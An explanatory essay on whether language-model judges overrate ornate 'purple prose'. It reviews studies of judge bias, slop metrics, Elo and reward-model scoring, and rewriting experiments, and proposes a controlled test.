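# Do language-model judges reward purple prose?

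## What is purple prose, and how do language models come to judge it?

Purple prose is writing with more ornament than the passage needs, which makes it slower to read or harder to understand. Ornament here means rare words, piled-up modifiers and figures of speech such as metaphor. The term goes back to the Roman poet Horace, who complained in the *Ars Poetica* about poets who sew a purple patch or two onto a serious work, such as descriptions of a grove or the river Rhine that don't belong in the poem. Critics use the term disapprovingly, but no exact rule determines when it applies.

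Developers now use language models to score stories written by other models, and they publish the scores as leaderboards or use them in training. If these judges prefer elaborate diction and showy metaphor to plainer, better-controlled writing, the leaderboards can rank the wrong models first and the training can teach models to write purple prose. Testing for this preference requires a definition of purple prose that doesn't include all ornament, and some knowledge of how a judge's score is produced.

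### Ornate prose and purple prose

Ornate prose is writing dense in ornament, with no verdict on whether the ornament works. Herman Melville, Virginia Woolf and Vladimir Nabokov all wrote ornate prose that readers admire, so ornament is not in itself a fault. The trouble starts when it gets in the way of what the passage has to do. Here is a short scene in plain words:

> Nora came in out of the rain and put her father's keys on the table. The kettle was still warm. She called up the stairs, but nobody answered.

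And here is the same scene, overwritten:

> Nora drifted in from the lachrymose rain and surrendered her father's keys to the scarred, patient, long-suffering table. The kettle, a lighthouse gone dark, was still putting down roots of warmth. She cast her voice up the crepuscular stairs, and silence answered in a language older than absence.

"Lachrymose" (tearful) and "crepuscular" (dim, as at dusk) are rare words. Three modifiers describe a table that matters only as a place to put keys. The description of the kettle mixes metaphors by giving a lighthouse roots. "A language older than absence" is meaningless, because nothing in the house could make it true or false.

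The overwritten version also obscures a plot clue. Readers can infer from a warm kettle in a silent house that somebody left a few minutes ago, but that clue is easy to miss when the kettle has "gone dark" and gives off warmth in the same sentence. A different figure of speech could have made the clue clearer, such as "The kettle held its heat like a chair someone has just left."

### How experts classify the faults

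Professional writers who edit machine text treat purple prose as a separate fault. Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2024), in *Can AI writing be salvaged?*, asked eight writers from graduate creative-writing programmes to edit 200 machine-written paragraphs and label each change in their own words. The writers made roughly 1,600 edits under 50 labels, which the researchers merged into seven categories: cliché, unnecessary exposition, purple prose, poor sentence structure, lack of specific detail, awkward word choice and inconsistent tense. The researchers kept a category only if at least four writers had contributed labels to it. Six writers contributed labels to purple prose, including "overwrought", "ornamental" and "mixed metaphor".

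Eighteen writers then applied the seven categories to 1,057 paragraphs by three 2024 models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 70B) and made 8,035 edits. In one paragraph, a mother's sobs "emerged from this deep well of unspoken expectations", and the editor's version begins "She cried." Awkward wording, poor sentence structure, needless exposition and cliché made up 83% of the edits, while purple prose and the two remaining categories made up 17%. Purple prose might have been more common if the prompt had not told the models to avoid ornamental language.

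The category's boundaries are also unclear. When three writers edited the same paragraph, one marked a clause about "an unsettling sense of mystery" as purple prose, another marked an overlapping stretch as cliché, and the third left it alone. Chakrabarty and colleagues point out that purple prose can be original or clichéd.

In *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text*, Shaib, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2025) asked 19 people who work in fields such as writing, linguistics and language technology to define "slop", a popular term for low-quality AI text. They sorted the answers into three themes: information utility (is the text dense and relevant?), information quality (is it accurate and suitably balanced?) and style quality. Purple prose is not a separate category, but its elements fall under style quality, where "verbosity" includes flowery description and "word complexity" includes the overuse of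 rare words. Five of the 19 respondents mentioned verbosity and one mentioned word complexity.

Three copy-editors then applied the scheme to news articles and answers to search queries, which give ornament less room than fiction does. They largely agreed on which stretches of an article were faulty, but hardly better than chance on whether a whole text was slop. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, ranged from −0.12 to 0.11 between pairs of editors. A measure that allows for how rarely they used the label reached only 0.07 to 0.21. Even professionals do not reliably agree on an overall verdict about a text's style, and any test of a machine judge has to account for that.

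### Slop without ornament, ornament without slop

Slop also has a narrower meaning, used from here on, that a program can count. It is the words, phrases and sentence patterns that language models use far more often than human writers do. In *Antislop*, Paech, Roush and colleagues (2025) measure it by dividing a pattern's frequency in a model's output by its frequency in human text. In 2,000 pieces of creative writing by Google's model Gemma 3 12B, the name "Elara" appeared 85,513 times as often as in human writing, and "shimmered" 2,882 times as often. In *Language Models are Lazy Poets*, Matthews and Hamilton (2026) generated over 1.1 million poems with 16 models and found that the models rely on a small stock of words, openings and rhymes although they have a large one available. A slop score counts listed items of this kind relative to the length of a text, and some creative-writing leaderboards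 mark models down for a high score.

The word "shimmered" is both slop and ornament, so the two are easy to confuse. Two passages in Massaro (2026), *Literary Non-Style in LLM-Generated Text*, show the difference. One comes from a memoir generated with ChatGPT, whose narrator has "spent countless hours" reading and arrives at "a sense of self". It contains almost no rare words or metaphors, but it is still slop. "Despite these challenges" appears 16 times in the short book, and "I began to" appears more than 50 times.

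The other passage is by the American historian Henry Adams, who writes of himself, "Probably no child, born in the year, held better cards than he," and extends the metaphor with marked cards and an excellent hand. His prose is ornate, but it isn't slop. In an excerpt of about 33,000 words from his book, the number of different four-word sequences is 99% of the total, so he almost never repeats one. The figure for the ChatGPT memoir is 76%.

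Machine prose also has oddities that a list of overused phrases would miss by design, such as word pairs with no record in ordinary usage. *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?* (2026) compared models' text with the same text after translation into Japanese and back, and reported that almost all the leading models used more of these pairs than the back-translated versions did.

### How a language-model judge works

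A language-model judge is a language model prompted to score a text or choose the better of two. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) describes the process as combining the text with a context, which holds the instructions, and having the model generate an evaluation. The model produces its verdict token by token, as it would any other text.

The developer's instructions to the judge are called the prompt. In a typical prompt from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the developer tells the model that it is an expert evaluator and requires it to write out its reasoning before giving a rating from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, accuracy and clarity. For a story, the developer would substitute criteria such as character, plot, originality and style. A list of criteria that the judge scores one by one is called a rubric, and the developer can combine the separate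 scores into a total. The wording matters a lot, since a criterion like "vivid imagery" encourages the judge to reward ornament more than one like "every image earns its place" does.

In a pairwise comparison, the judge is given two texts and picks the better one, sometimes with the option of a tie or with a margin of preference. Gu and colleagues cite evidence that judges agree with people more closely in this format than when they give scores. However, the order of the texts can affect the verdict. For *LitBench*, a benchmark of paired stories from Reddit, Fein, Russo and colleagues (2025) gave their judges each pair in both orders and averaged the results to account for this.

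Language-model judges are attractive for fiction because a story has no single right answer to check it against. Two stories written to the same prompt can differ in every sentence and both be good. Older automatic measures such as BLEU and ROUGE count the words a text shares with a reference text, and *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (2026) notes that they often miss higher-level qualities such as how a text is organised. Human experts can assess those qualities, but they are expensive. The writers who edited paragraphs for Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu earned $100 for a batch of 25, which took about three hours. Paying people at that rate would be hard for a leaderboard that compares dozens of models on thousands of pages.

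### From verdicts to ratings and rewards

An Elo-style rating turns many pairwise verdicts into one number per model. The method comes from chess. If models A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, the expected result for A is

E_A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)).

After each comparison, A's rating changes by K × (result − E_A), where the result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and K sets the step size. If a model rated 1,600 meets one rated 1,200 and K is 32, its expected result, E_A, is 0.91, so a win adds 3 points and a loss subtracts 29. The EQ-Bench website hosts leaderboards for emotional intelligence and creative writing. EQ-Bench calculates the Elo scores on the emotional-intelligence board from pairwise comparisons made by a language model.

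*Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026) names two weaknesses of such ratings. They depend on the order in which the comparisons enter the calculation, and judges can hold circular preferences (A over B, B over C, C over A) that no single ranking can represent. Ratings also reflect the judge's tastes, so if the judge favours ornate stories, models that write them get higher ratings, and the calculation doesn't show the reason.

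A reward model is a model that developers train on preferences so that it gives any text a score. Fein and colleagues trained several on 43,827 pairs of Reddit stories, counting the story with clearly more upvotes as the preferred one. In the standard version the model gives each story a reward r, and training reduces the loss

−log σ(r_preferred − r_rejected),

where σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. When the two rewards are equal the loss is 0.69; when the preferred story leads by 2 it falls to 0.13. The loss contains no term for why readers preferred a story. Any feature that tends to accompany winning can raise the reward, and ornament may be one of them.

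Developers use reward models to pick the best of several drafts, as *StoryAlign* (2026) does with sets of 16 stories, or to provide the score that a language model is trained to raise. A model trained this way learns to write in the styles that the reward model scores highly.

### Ornateness bias as a testable claim

Ornateness bias is a judge's tendency to score a text higher for its ornament when its other merits are equal or worse. A simple equation makes the claim testable:

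score = a × quality + b × ornateness + error

The coefficient a measures how strongly the score follows quality. The coefficient b measures how much the score changes when ornateness rises by one unit and quality stays the same. A judge has an ornateness bias if b is above zero. A high score for Nabokov doesn't establish this bias, since the quality term can account for the score. A biased judge will still score a plain text above an ornate one if the plain text is sufficiently better.

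Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, built a statistical model of the same form, in which a judge's underlying score is a multiple of human preference plus weighted features of the text. On user votes from Chatbot Arena, where people compare the answers of two anonymous chatbots, all six judges they tested gave more credit for bold type than people did. Scale AI also controls for the length and formatting of answers when it ranks chatbots by human votes, according to its *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025).

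Substituting human preference for quality changes the question, though. If ordinary readers share the judge's bias toward ornate prose, the preference term absorbs that bias, and the coefficient on ornateness can be zero even when the judge overrates purple prose.

### Why holding quality fixed is hard

Researchers can't observe quality directly, so they use ratings, which are noisy. Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, show the effect of such noise using simulated data in which ice cream sales and swimming-pool deaths both rise on hot days. The two correlate at 0.49. Controlling for the recorded temperature reduces the correlation to −0.02, but controlling for people's rough impressions of the heat only reduces it to 0.33. This false effect appeared in 92% of 10,000 repetitions. Larger samples make the problem worse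 because researchers detect the remaining spurious correlation with more confidence.

The same thing can happen with ornament. Suppose a judge responds to quality alone, so that the true b is zero, and suppose that the better stories in a sample also happen to be the more ornate ones. Put quality and ornateness on a standard scale, let r be the correlation between them, and let k be the reliability of the quality ratings, meaning the share of their variation that reflects real quality. If the rest is random noise, a large sample will yield

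estimated b = a × r(1 − k) / (1 − k r²).

When *r* is 0.5 and *k* is 0.4, the estimated bias is a third of *a*, even though the true bias is zero. With better ratings, where *k* is 0.8, the estimate is still an eighth of *a*. If the ornate stories in the sample tend to be worse, *r* is negative and the error reverses direction, so it can hide a real bias. Maia Polo and colleagues therefore warn that the coefficients they estimate from observed data describe associations, not causes.

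An experiment avoids some of this. A researcher can take one story, make its style more ornate, leave the events alone and see whether the score moves. But style is part of quality, as the kettle showed, so the rewrite changes both terms at once:

change in score = a × change in quality + b × change in ornateness

If a judge gives any credit to quality (a above zero) and scores a rewrite higher than the original even though it is no better, b must be positive. A higher score for a rewrite that is better doesn't show that b is positive, so the experimenter needs evidence of the rewrite's quality that doesn't come from the judge being tested.

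## Does a judge's score rise when only the style becomes more ornate?

A few researchers have reworded texts while trying to keep the content the same, then compared the automatic scores. When Christoph Heilig of Ludwig Maximilian University in Munich made a short piece of fiction more and more ornate, OpenAI's models scored it higher, even after it stopped making sense. In a reverse test, two other models lowered their scores by only about half a point when famous passages lost their rarer words or their imagery. The remaining experiments, on creativity tests and research papers, show that wording alone can change a score, but their rewording changed length or familiarity as well as ornament.

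### Adding ornament to a plain scene

Heilig began with three sentences: "The man walked down the street. It was raining. He saw a surveillance camera." He then wrote increasingly far-fetched versions, using words from categories such as the body, film noir and technical jargon. He asked GPT models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, to rate the versions out of ten for literary quality, and repeated the tests many times. AFP reported his results in March 2026 in *ChatGPT's taste for literary nonsense sparks alarm*, published by The Star.

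GPT rated highly one of the most extreme versions, which begins "Goetterdaemmerung's corpus haemorrhaged through cryptographic hash, eschaton pooling in existential void beneath fluorescent hum." Götterdämmerung is the twilight of the gods, the eschaton is the end of the world, and a cryptographic hash is a short code that a computer calculates from a file. The passage still has the body, the noir lighting and the jargon, but the man, the street and the camera are gone, and a reader can't tell what happens.

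Heilig found that the models consistently rated such nonsense higher, even with their "reasoning" features on, which make a model work through intermediate steps before it answers. A developer might have expected those steps to help the models detect meaningless sentences.

If a judge scores an ornate rewrite higher than the original even though the rewrite is worse, that indicates a bias toward ornateness. The rewrite's loss of content strengthens this inference, because a text that no longer informs the reader should score lower.

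However, Heilig's versions differ from the original in more than their ornament. Besides rare words and metaphors, they contain jargon, allusions to myth, clipped syntax and strangeness. GPT might reward only one of these features. The experiment is therefore good evidence that GPT models overrate one kind of purple prose, but weaker evidence about which feature they overrate. Adding one feature at a time, in versions of equal length, would show which ones raise the score.

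The early steps are also hard to interpret because the three sentences of the starting text are so flat that almost any addition could improve them. If Heilig had added that the man turned up his collar when he saw the camera, a higher score would have been fair. It would be more informative to compare a sensible, moderately ornate version with a senseless one. AFP's story in The Star gives no scores for either and doesn't say how many times the test was repeated, so the size of the effect is unclear.

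Another problem is that all the versions come from one scene. Rating the same text a hundred times gives a precise estimate of the model's verdict on that text but no information about others. The texts are also very short. A judge that reads two strange sentences with no context may treat them as experimental poetry, and it might give a lower score to a ten-page story in the same style. AFP mentions no human raters, so the claim that the extreme versions are worse rests on Heilig's judgment. Most readers would probably agree with him, although Henry Shevlin, a Cambridge researcher who was not involved in the work, doubted that people are very different from GPT here.

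Heilig also added nonsense to an argument before asking GPT to evaluate it. The nonsense sometimes made the evaluation more favorable and sometimes less. A simple bias toward ornament would only make it more favorable, so this result suggests a broader weakness, that strange and irrelevant text disturbs judgments of other material. Adding equally irrelevant text in plain words would show whether ornament contributes to the effect.

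Heilig had published details of a similar experiment in August 2025. Afterwards he noticed that GPT called some of his test phrases a "literary experiment", which suggested that somebody at OpenAI had seen the work and modified the chatbot to recognise them. The phrases may also have entered the training data unintentionally, or GPT may describe any text this odd as an experiment. In each case the old phrases are no longer a reliable test, because a later model might give them a low score only because it had learned to recognise them.

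All of these models come from OpenAI. The nearest evidence on other families comes from an experiment that worked in the opposite direction.

### Taking ornament out of famous prose

If a judge rewards ornament, removing it should lower the score. Moëll (2026), in *What is Good?*, tested this on five passages by Toni Morrison, Gabriel García Márquez, Virginia Woolf, F. Scott Fitzgerald and George Orwell. He rewrote each passage by hand in six ways and had two reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 and Qwen's QwQ, score the originals and the rewrites on a ten-point scale. The DeepSeek figures below are averages over five runs. QwQ was run once, and one of its evaluations failed.

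| Change to the passage | Points lost, DeepSeek R1 | Points lost, QwQ |
|---|---|---|
| Common synonyms for sophisticated words | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| No metaphors, sensory detail or concrete images | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Short, uniform sentences | 1.99 | 1.20 |
| Generic, neutral voice | 2.34 | 4.50 |
| Complex sentences broken into fragments | 2.78 | 3.20 |
| All of these together | 5.64 | 3.80 |

The two changes that remove ornament most directly, in the top two rows, lowered the score least. Replacing Morrison's words presumably made her prose somewhat worse, so part of the 0.41-point drop is a fair penalty for lower quality. Any bias toward ornament must therefore be smaller than 0.41 points.

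That ceiling applies only to the amount of ornament that Moëll removed, and the vocabulary changes were small. In the opening of *Beloved*, "spiteful" became "mean" and "venom" became "anger". The passage has no words as rare as "lachrymose" or "crepuscular", so a judge could score "venom" no higher than "anger" and still reward "eschaton". The imagery test is stronger evidence because it removed metaphors and sensory detail from the work of writers who depend on them. A judge that strongly favored imagery should have taken off more than about half a point.

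The passages may have kept high scores because they are famous. In a companion test, DeepSeek rated 30 texts and named the author or the work in its written reasoning for four of the five literary ones, including those by Morrison, García Márquez and Woolf. A model that recognizes *Beloved* may keep the score high when a few words change and lower it only when the rewrite no longer resembles the book. Scores would then fall slightly when the vocabulary changes and sharply when the voice changes, whether or not the model favors ornate prose. Moëll acknowledges this problem but points out that the heavily altered versions lost points even though the originals were famous.

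The large loss for broken-up sentences could mean that the models reward elaborate syntax, since long, winding sentences are common in ornate prose. But chopping Fitzgerald's sentences into fragments, which lowered his score by 6.2 points, also ruins their rhythm, and a careful human reader might have taken off just as much. Moëll collected no human ratings, so either explanation could be right.

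His statistics also overstate how certain the results are. The 95% confidence interval for vocabulary, 0.24 to 0.59 points, treats 25 measurements as independent, but they are five readings of each of five passages. The results for voice suggest that five other authors could give quite different averages, since making the voice generic lowered Woolf's score by 5.7 points and Orwell's by only 0.4.

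Moëll found that DeepSeek's reasoning often praised "precise vocabulary" in the good texts, yet simplifying the vocabulary hardly changed its scores. Whether a judge's explanations praise lush imagery or never mention it, they may not show how much the imagery affects its scores.

Another result points toward a bias for ornate prose. Moëll wrote five new passages in the styles of well-known novelists, with invented characters and settings so that the model couldn't recognise them. Over five runs, the imitations averaged 7.8 and the real passages 9.3. The Morrison imitation, which includes the sentence "The barn remembered", averaged 9.0. The imitation of Kazuo Ishiguro, whose narrators tend to speak plainly, averaged 5.8. The gap between these two imitations could arise because the judge overrates ornament or because Moëll imitates Morrison better than Ishiguro. One passage per author is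 too few to tell which.

Heilig's and Moëll's findings are compatible. They used different models, and Heilig added ornament to a text with almost no merit, while Moëll made texts plainer that already scored 9 or 10. The effect of ornament may differ between the two ends of the scale. A judge's score could change a lot when a dense cluster of rare words is added, but barely change when a few moderately uncommon ones are removed.

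### Ornament, length and machine style

Purple prose is usually longer than the plain version of the same scene. The overwritten account of Nora and the kettle has 48 words, and the plain one has 28. A judge that simply preferred longer texts would therefore appear to prefer ornate ones. Research on a creativity test shows how large this confusion between length and style can be.

In the Alternate Uses Task, people think of unusual uses for an ordinary object such as a brick. Urban, Kmoníčková and Urban (2025), in *AI is Misled by GenAI*, gave a modified version of the task to seven language models and 30 people. They then "humanized" the models' answers by rewording them to be less verbose while keeping the core ideas. They scored both sets for originality with four automatic tools.

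The original machine answers outscored the human ones by a median of 1.46 standard deviations (Cohen's d). After rewording, the gap was 0.80. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average machine answer beat about 93% of human answers before the rewording and about 79% after it. The rewording was meant to keep the ideas the same, so about 45% of the mach answers' advantage came from their wording.

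The experiment's design suits a causal claim, but it concerns verbosity more than ornament, and none of its four tools is a language model prompted to act as a judge. Two of them, OCSAI and CLAUS, are language models trained on human ratings of earlier answers to the task. The other two calculate semantic distance, a measure of how far apart the object and the answer lie in a numerical map of word meanings. This measure doesn't assess style, but extra words can change its result just by moving the answer to a different place on the map.

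*The Effect of Idea Elaboration on the Automatic Assessment of Idea Originality* (Domanti, Agnoli and colleagues, 2026) tested ChatGPT-4o as a prompted judge, alongside OCSAI and CLAUS. All three rated 4,813 answers in Italian about shoes and forks, of which 3,548 came from ChatGPT-4o and the rest from 81 psychology students. Two trained people had already rated every answer from 1 to 5 without knowing who or what had produced it, and ChatGPT-4o received the same instructions they did.

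Human raters gave ChatGPT-4o's answers an average of 1.99, below the 2.11 they gave to the more original half of the students. ChatGPT-4o gave its own answers an average of 3.49, above the 3.07 it gave to the half of the students it rated more original. OCSAI and CLAUS also scored ChatGPT-4o's answers higher. When Domanti and colleagues controlled for elaboration by scoring only the core idea of each answer, ChatGPT-4o's answers no longer scored higher.

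An example from earlier work by Arora and colleagues shows what such a cut removes. A model proposed a "Portable Zen Garden", made by filling a shoe with fine sand and adding pebbles and a rake made from toothpicks. The core idea is the three-word name. The sand and the toothpicks are elaboration, but they tell the reader how the idea works, so cutting them removes content rather than purple prose. The evidence on this kind of cut is also mixed. Arora and colleagues shortened machine answers in the same way and found that OCSAI still rated them above human ones.

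A test of ornament in fiction has to hold length constant. But an experiment on research papers suggests that length doesn't fully explain higher scores, because scores there rose while the style moved toward shorter sentences.

*LLM-REVal* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2025) simulated the peer review of machine-learning papers. The main judge, DeepSeek R1, played three reviewers and a chair who weighed up their reports, and a paper needed an average of 6 out of 10 for acceptance. To test the effect of style, the researchers had a language model polish human-written papers paragraph by paragraph, changing the phrasing but keeping the content. The average score rose with the share of text polished, from 5.69 before polishing to 5.94 when 40% of the text was polished.

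A quarter of a point can affect acceptance because most papers in the simulation scored close to the threshold. The gap between machine-written and human papers in the main comparison was 0.28 points, and 78% of the machine-written papers were accepted, compared with 49% of the human ones. In another part of the study, low-scoring human papers gained 0.36 points after a model revised them in response to the reviews. Polishing the phrasing of less than half of the text raised scores by about two-thirds as much.

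Some of the gain could be an artefact of how the papers were selected. The polished papers averaged 5.69 before polishing, compared with 5.94 for the full set of 100 human papers, so they were probably a weaker group. If the researchers picked them for their low scores, some of those scores were low by chance, and a second reading would have raised the average even without polishing. Chance wouldn't explain why more polishing brought higher scores, though, so it can't easily account for the whole effect.

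The favoured style combined ornate vocabulary with plain structure. Polishing moved most features of the human papers toward those of machine-written papers, which had shorter sentences and paragraphs and more varied vocabulary. The machine-written papers also had a higher Flesch-Kincaid grade (13.3 against 11.5), a measure of reading difficulty that rises with sentence length and syllables per word. Since their sentences were shorter, the higher grade must come from longer words.

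Across 200 papers, the review score correlated positively with word variety (0.28) and Flesch-Kincaid grade (0.19), and negatively with the share of subordinate clauses (−0.27). These correlations are weak and don't show which feature changed the scores in the polishing test. They do suggest that a judge can favour fancier words and simpler sentences at the same time. If so, a single measure of ornateness would obscure the pattern.

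Two other explanations remain. Polishing may have made the papers clearer, and clearer papers deserve better reviews. Li and colleagues asked people to compare human-written and machine-written papers in the 15 pairs where the judge had most favoured the machine-written paper, and people more often chose the human-written one. But the researchers didn't ask anyone to compare a paper with its polished version. Rewording by a model also makes a text more like other model-written text, and a judge could reward that likeness whether the result is ornate or plain.

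### The missing experiment

A test of ornateness bias in fiction would combine the best features of these studies: Heilig's graded versions, Moëll's real prose and the blind human raters of Domanti and colleagues. It would start from new stories by accomplished writers whom the judges can't recognise, and it would need versions in which ornament and quality vary separately. If the only choices are a good plain story and a bad ornate one, a judge that picks the ornate version has made a mistake, but the cause is unclear. It may like ornament, or it may be unable to see the damage. Four versions of one sentence from the kettle scene show how to separate these:

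| | Does its job | Gets in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | The kettle was still warm. | The kettle was warm, which is a thing that kettles sometimes are. |
| Ornate | The kettle held its heat like a chair someone has just left. | The kettle, a lighthouse gone dark, was still putting down roots of warmth. |

Each story would be written in all four forms, with the same events and about the same length. The ornate forms would come in light, medium and heavy versions, to show when readers start to lose patience and whether the judges' scores ever drop. Another version would reword the plain story without adding ornament, because rewording alone might change a score.

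Professional writers should do most of the rewriting. If a language model did all of it, every ornate version would also be more machine-like, which is the same problem the polishing test has. Having a model rewrite some of the stories to the same specification would measure the effect of familiarity directly.

The researchers would also have to check that the content had stayed the same. They could ask a separate group of readers simple questions about the events, such as whether somebody had been in the house a few minutes before Nora arrived. If fewer readers of the lighthouse version answered correctly, the researchers would know that its ornament had made the story harder to understand, without having to ask anyone's opinion of the style.

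Skilled readers would then compare the versions in pairs, without labels showing who or what wrote them, because such labels can badly distort the result. *Everyone prefers human writers, including AI* (2025) tested 556 people and 13 models on passages from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, a book that retells one trivial incident in 99 ways. Both people and models judged the same features in opposite ways depending on whether they believed a human or a machine was the author. Queneau's book is close to the material this experiment needs, but it is too famous to use because the judges may recognise it.

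Several readers have to judge each pair, because individual readers disagree so much about style. If a single reader's judgments have a reliability of r, the average of n readers has a reliability of

n × r / (1 + (n − 1) × r).

If a single reader's rating has a reliability (r) of 0.3, it is a poor guide to quality, but the average of ten readers' ratings has a reliability of 0.81. Using that average makes the false bias from noisy quality ratings much smaller, but doesn't eliminate it.

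The number of stories matters even more than the number of readers. Suppose researchers record whether the readers and the judge each preferred the purple version of a story to the plain one, then compare the percentage of stories for which each preferred the purple version. With 200 stories, the difference between the two percentages has a standard error of about 5 points, so the researchers could just detect a gap of 10 points. With 30 stories the standard error is about 13 points, and with five, the number of passages in Moëll's experiment, it is over 30. Asking the judge again about the same stories doesn't reduce this error much.

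The researchers should use judges from several developers and show them each pair in both orders. They should also test more than one prompt, including one that doesn't mention vividness or imagery. They would have to keep the stories off the internet until the tests were over, given what may have happened to Heilig's phrases.

Suppose the readers choose the lighthouse version over the plain original in 20% of stories and a judge chooses it in 60%. The judge overrates purple prose by 40 percentage points relative to these readers. If it also chooses the chair version over the plain original more often than the readers do, it is rewarding ornament itself. If it matches the readers there, and also fails to mark down the plain sentence about what kettles sometimes are, it doesn't detect bad writing of any kind, and a penalty on ornate words would not correct that.

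## How far do model judges and skilled readers disagree about real stories?

Whole texts differ in plot, character, length and authorship as well as ornament, so a judge and a reader can disagree for many reasons. The disagreements are often large. In one comparison, an automatic grader matched professional writers' choices less than half the time. In another, three language models rated machine-written stories nearly two points higher on a five-point scale than trained human raters did. Ornament may explain part of this, but machine-written stories also tend to be longer and more elaborate than human ones. Most of the studies don't show whether a judge is rewarding the elaboration or the machine style as a whole.

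### Professional writers and an automatic grader

Surge AI's *Hemingway-bench* is a leaderboard that ranks language models by how professional writers rate the models' writing. The judges include screenwriters, poets, speechwriters and copy-editors. They read two models' responses to the same prompt without knowing which model wrote which, score both for overall quality, and assess eight narrower qualities such as creativity, coherence, verbosity and humour. The ranking is based on more than 5,000 comparisons.

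Surge AI also compared the writers' verdicts with those of the automatic grader for EQ-Bench's creative-writing leaderboard, which uses Claude 3.7. The grader agreed with the writers "as little as 43% of the time". Choosing between two texts at random would produce about 50% agreement.

The 43% is the lowest rate of agreement, and Surge doesn't give the average, the number of comparisons behind the figure, or the group of texts it came from. The lowest of several rates can be low by chance. If Surge had split 2,000 comparisons into 20 groups of 100, and the grader's true rate of agreement were 52% in every group, the lowest group would still come out at about 43%. The figure therefore doesn't show that the grader tends to choose the worse text. The average could be close to 50%, which would still be poor, or much higher if the 43% came from one unusual kind of prompt.

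Surge AI has a commercial interest in the result. It sells evaluation by human raters, and describes fielding them as the core of what it does. Evidence that automatic graders fail helps it sell that service. Surge also chose which examples to publish, so they could make the grader look worse than it usually is even if they are all accurate.

Some of the disagreement also has nothing to do with purple prose. Hemingway-bench includes business documents and emails to landlords as well as stories. In one example, an angry mother wants help writing a text message to her partner. The professional writer preferred a clear, firm message, while the EQ-Bench grader preferred a stiff one with formal headings, partly for its "world and atmosphere". That criterion makes sense for a short story but not for a text message.

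Other examples do involve ornament. One writer complained that a short speech thanking school staff with coffee was full of heavy metaphors better suited to an awards ceremony. Several writers unanimously rejected an overwritten story about starting college that the grader preferred. These are single cases, but they show that the writers didn't object to all rich language. They praised Gemini 3 Flash for strong vocabulary that didn't sound pretentious, and criticised Kimi K2 for strained phrases such as "prognosticative pastry".

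The automatic grader and the professional writers reached nearly opposite conclusions about at least one model, Kimi K2, which wrote the college story. Kimi K2 was second on EQ-Bench's leaderboard when Surge published its criticism, but 33rd of 35 models on Hemingway-bench in August 2026. Many newer models had joined by then, so the two positions aren't directly comparable. However, Gemini 3 Flash, whose version of the college story the writers preferred, was still ninth on Hemingway-bench.

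### Which features go with high scores?

Agreement rates don't show what a judge is responding to. Two groups of researchers tried to find out by measuring features of very short stories and relating them to the ratings.

In *Evaluating Creative Short Story Generation in Humans and Large Language Models*, Ismayilzada, Stevenson and van der Plas (2025) asked 60 people and 60 models to write stories of up to five sentences that included three given words, such as "stamp", "letter" and "send". Two psychology graduate students with creative-writing experience served as the experts. They and three models, Claude, Gemini and GPT-4, rated the creativity of all 431 stories that remained after the researchers removed unusable responses. Another 96 people without special training rated 273 of the stories.

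The researchers then used a regression, which estimates how strongly each feature is associated with the ratings when the other features are held constant. In the table below, the first two columns of numbers are average creativity ratings out of five, and the other three are regression coefficients.

| Raters | Human stories | Machine stories | Number of different words | Sentence complexity | Difference from other stories |
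|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two experts | 3.58 | 2.33 | 0.03 | −0.04 | 0.56 |
| Non-experts | 2.45 | 3.65 | 0.37 | 0.00 | −0.32 |
| Three language models | 2.41 | 4.26 | 0.42 | −0.06 | −0.58 |

The models and the experts ranked the two kinds of story in opposite orders. The models rated stories higher when they used a wider variety of words, but the experts didn't. The experts rated stories higher when they were unlike the others written from the same three words, while the models rated those stories lower.

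The vocabulary result does not necessarily show a bias toward ornate prose, because the measure counts how many different words a story contains, not how rare they are. The plain account of Nora and the kettle has 25 different words and the overwritten one has 41, but another two or three plain sentences would bring the first up to 41. The machine stories were longer than the human ones, so the measure partly reflects length. The researchers also tried average word length and readability, and they chose the count of different words because it correlated most strongly with the ratings. Choosing a measure that way tends to make the link look stronger.

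Sentence complexity, measured by how deeply phrases nest inside one another, had no detectable effect on any group's judgments, so there was no sign that the models reward elaborate syntax in itself. This fits the simulated peer review by Li and colleagues, in which scores rose with longer words but not with more complicated sentences.

The experts may have been biased against machine-written stories. Nobody told them who had written each story, but when the researchers asked them to guess, they were right 94% of the time. Machine stories are easy to spot when many of them use the same phrases. "In the heart of the" appeared 33 times in the machine stories, while no five-word phrase appeared more than twice in the human ones. If the experts recognised machine writing and gave it lower ratings for that reason, the gap between their ratings and the models' exaggerates the models' error.

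*Forma mentis networks predict creativity ratings of short texts* (Haim, Fischer and colleagues, University of Trento, 2026) used the same kind of task with different measurements. The researchers took 997 human stories that four people had already rated, and had GPT-3.5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,071 stories each. Each model rated the human stories and its own. The researchers turned every story into a network that links words that are close together in a sentence's grammatical structure. They trained a program to predict the ratings from the network's shape, the emotions its words express and the word count.

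Word count was the strongest predictor of the human ratings, although raters were told not to focus too much on length. People also tended to rate stories higher when their networks joined more words over longer distances. GPT-3.5's ratings of the human stories depended on much the same features, while Sonnet's depended more on words expressing joy and anger and less on length. On these measures, neither model rewarded complexity more than people did, which counts against the idea that model judges simply favor complexity.

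The Trento measurements don't include rare words, modifiers or metaphors, so they can't directly test for a bias toward ornate prose. The rankings of features may also be unreliable. The program predicted Sonnet's ratings with surprisingly high accuracy, 92% for human stories and almost 100% for Sonnet's own. The researchers treated the four ratings of each story as separate cases, and Sonnet's four ratings hardly varied. Unless they kept all four together when splitting the data into training and test sets, the training data often included the answer for a story in the test.

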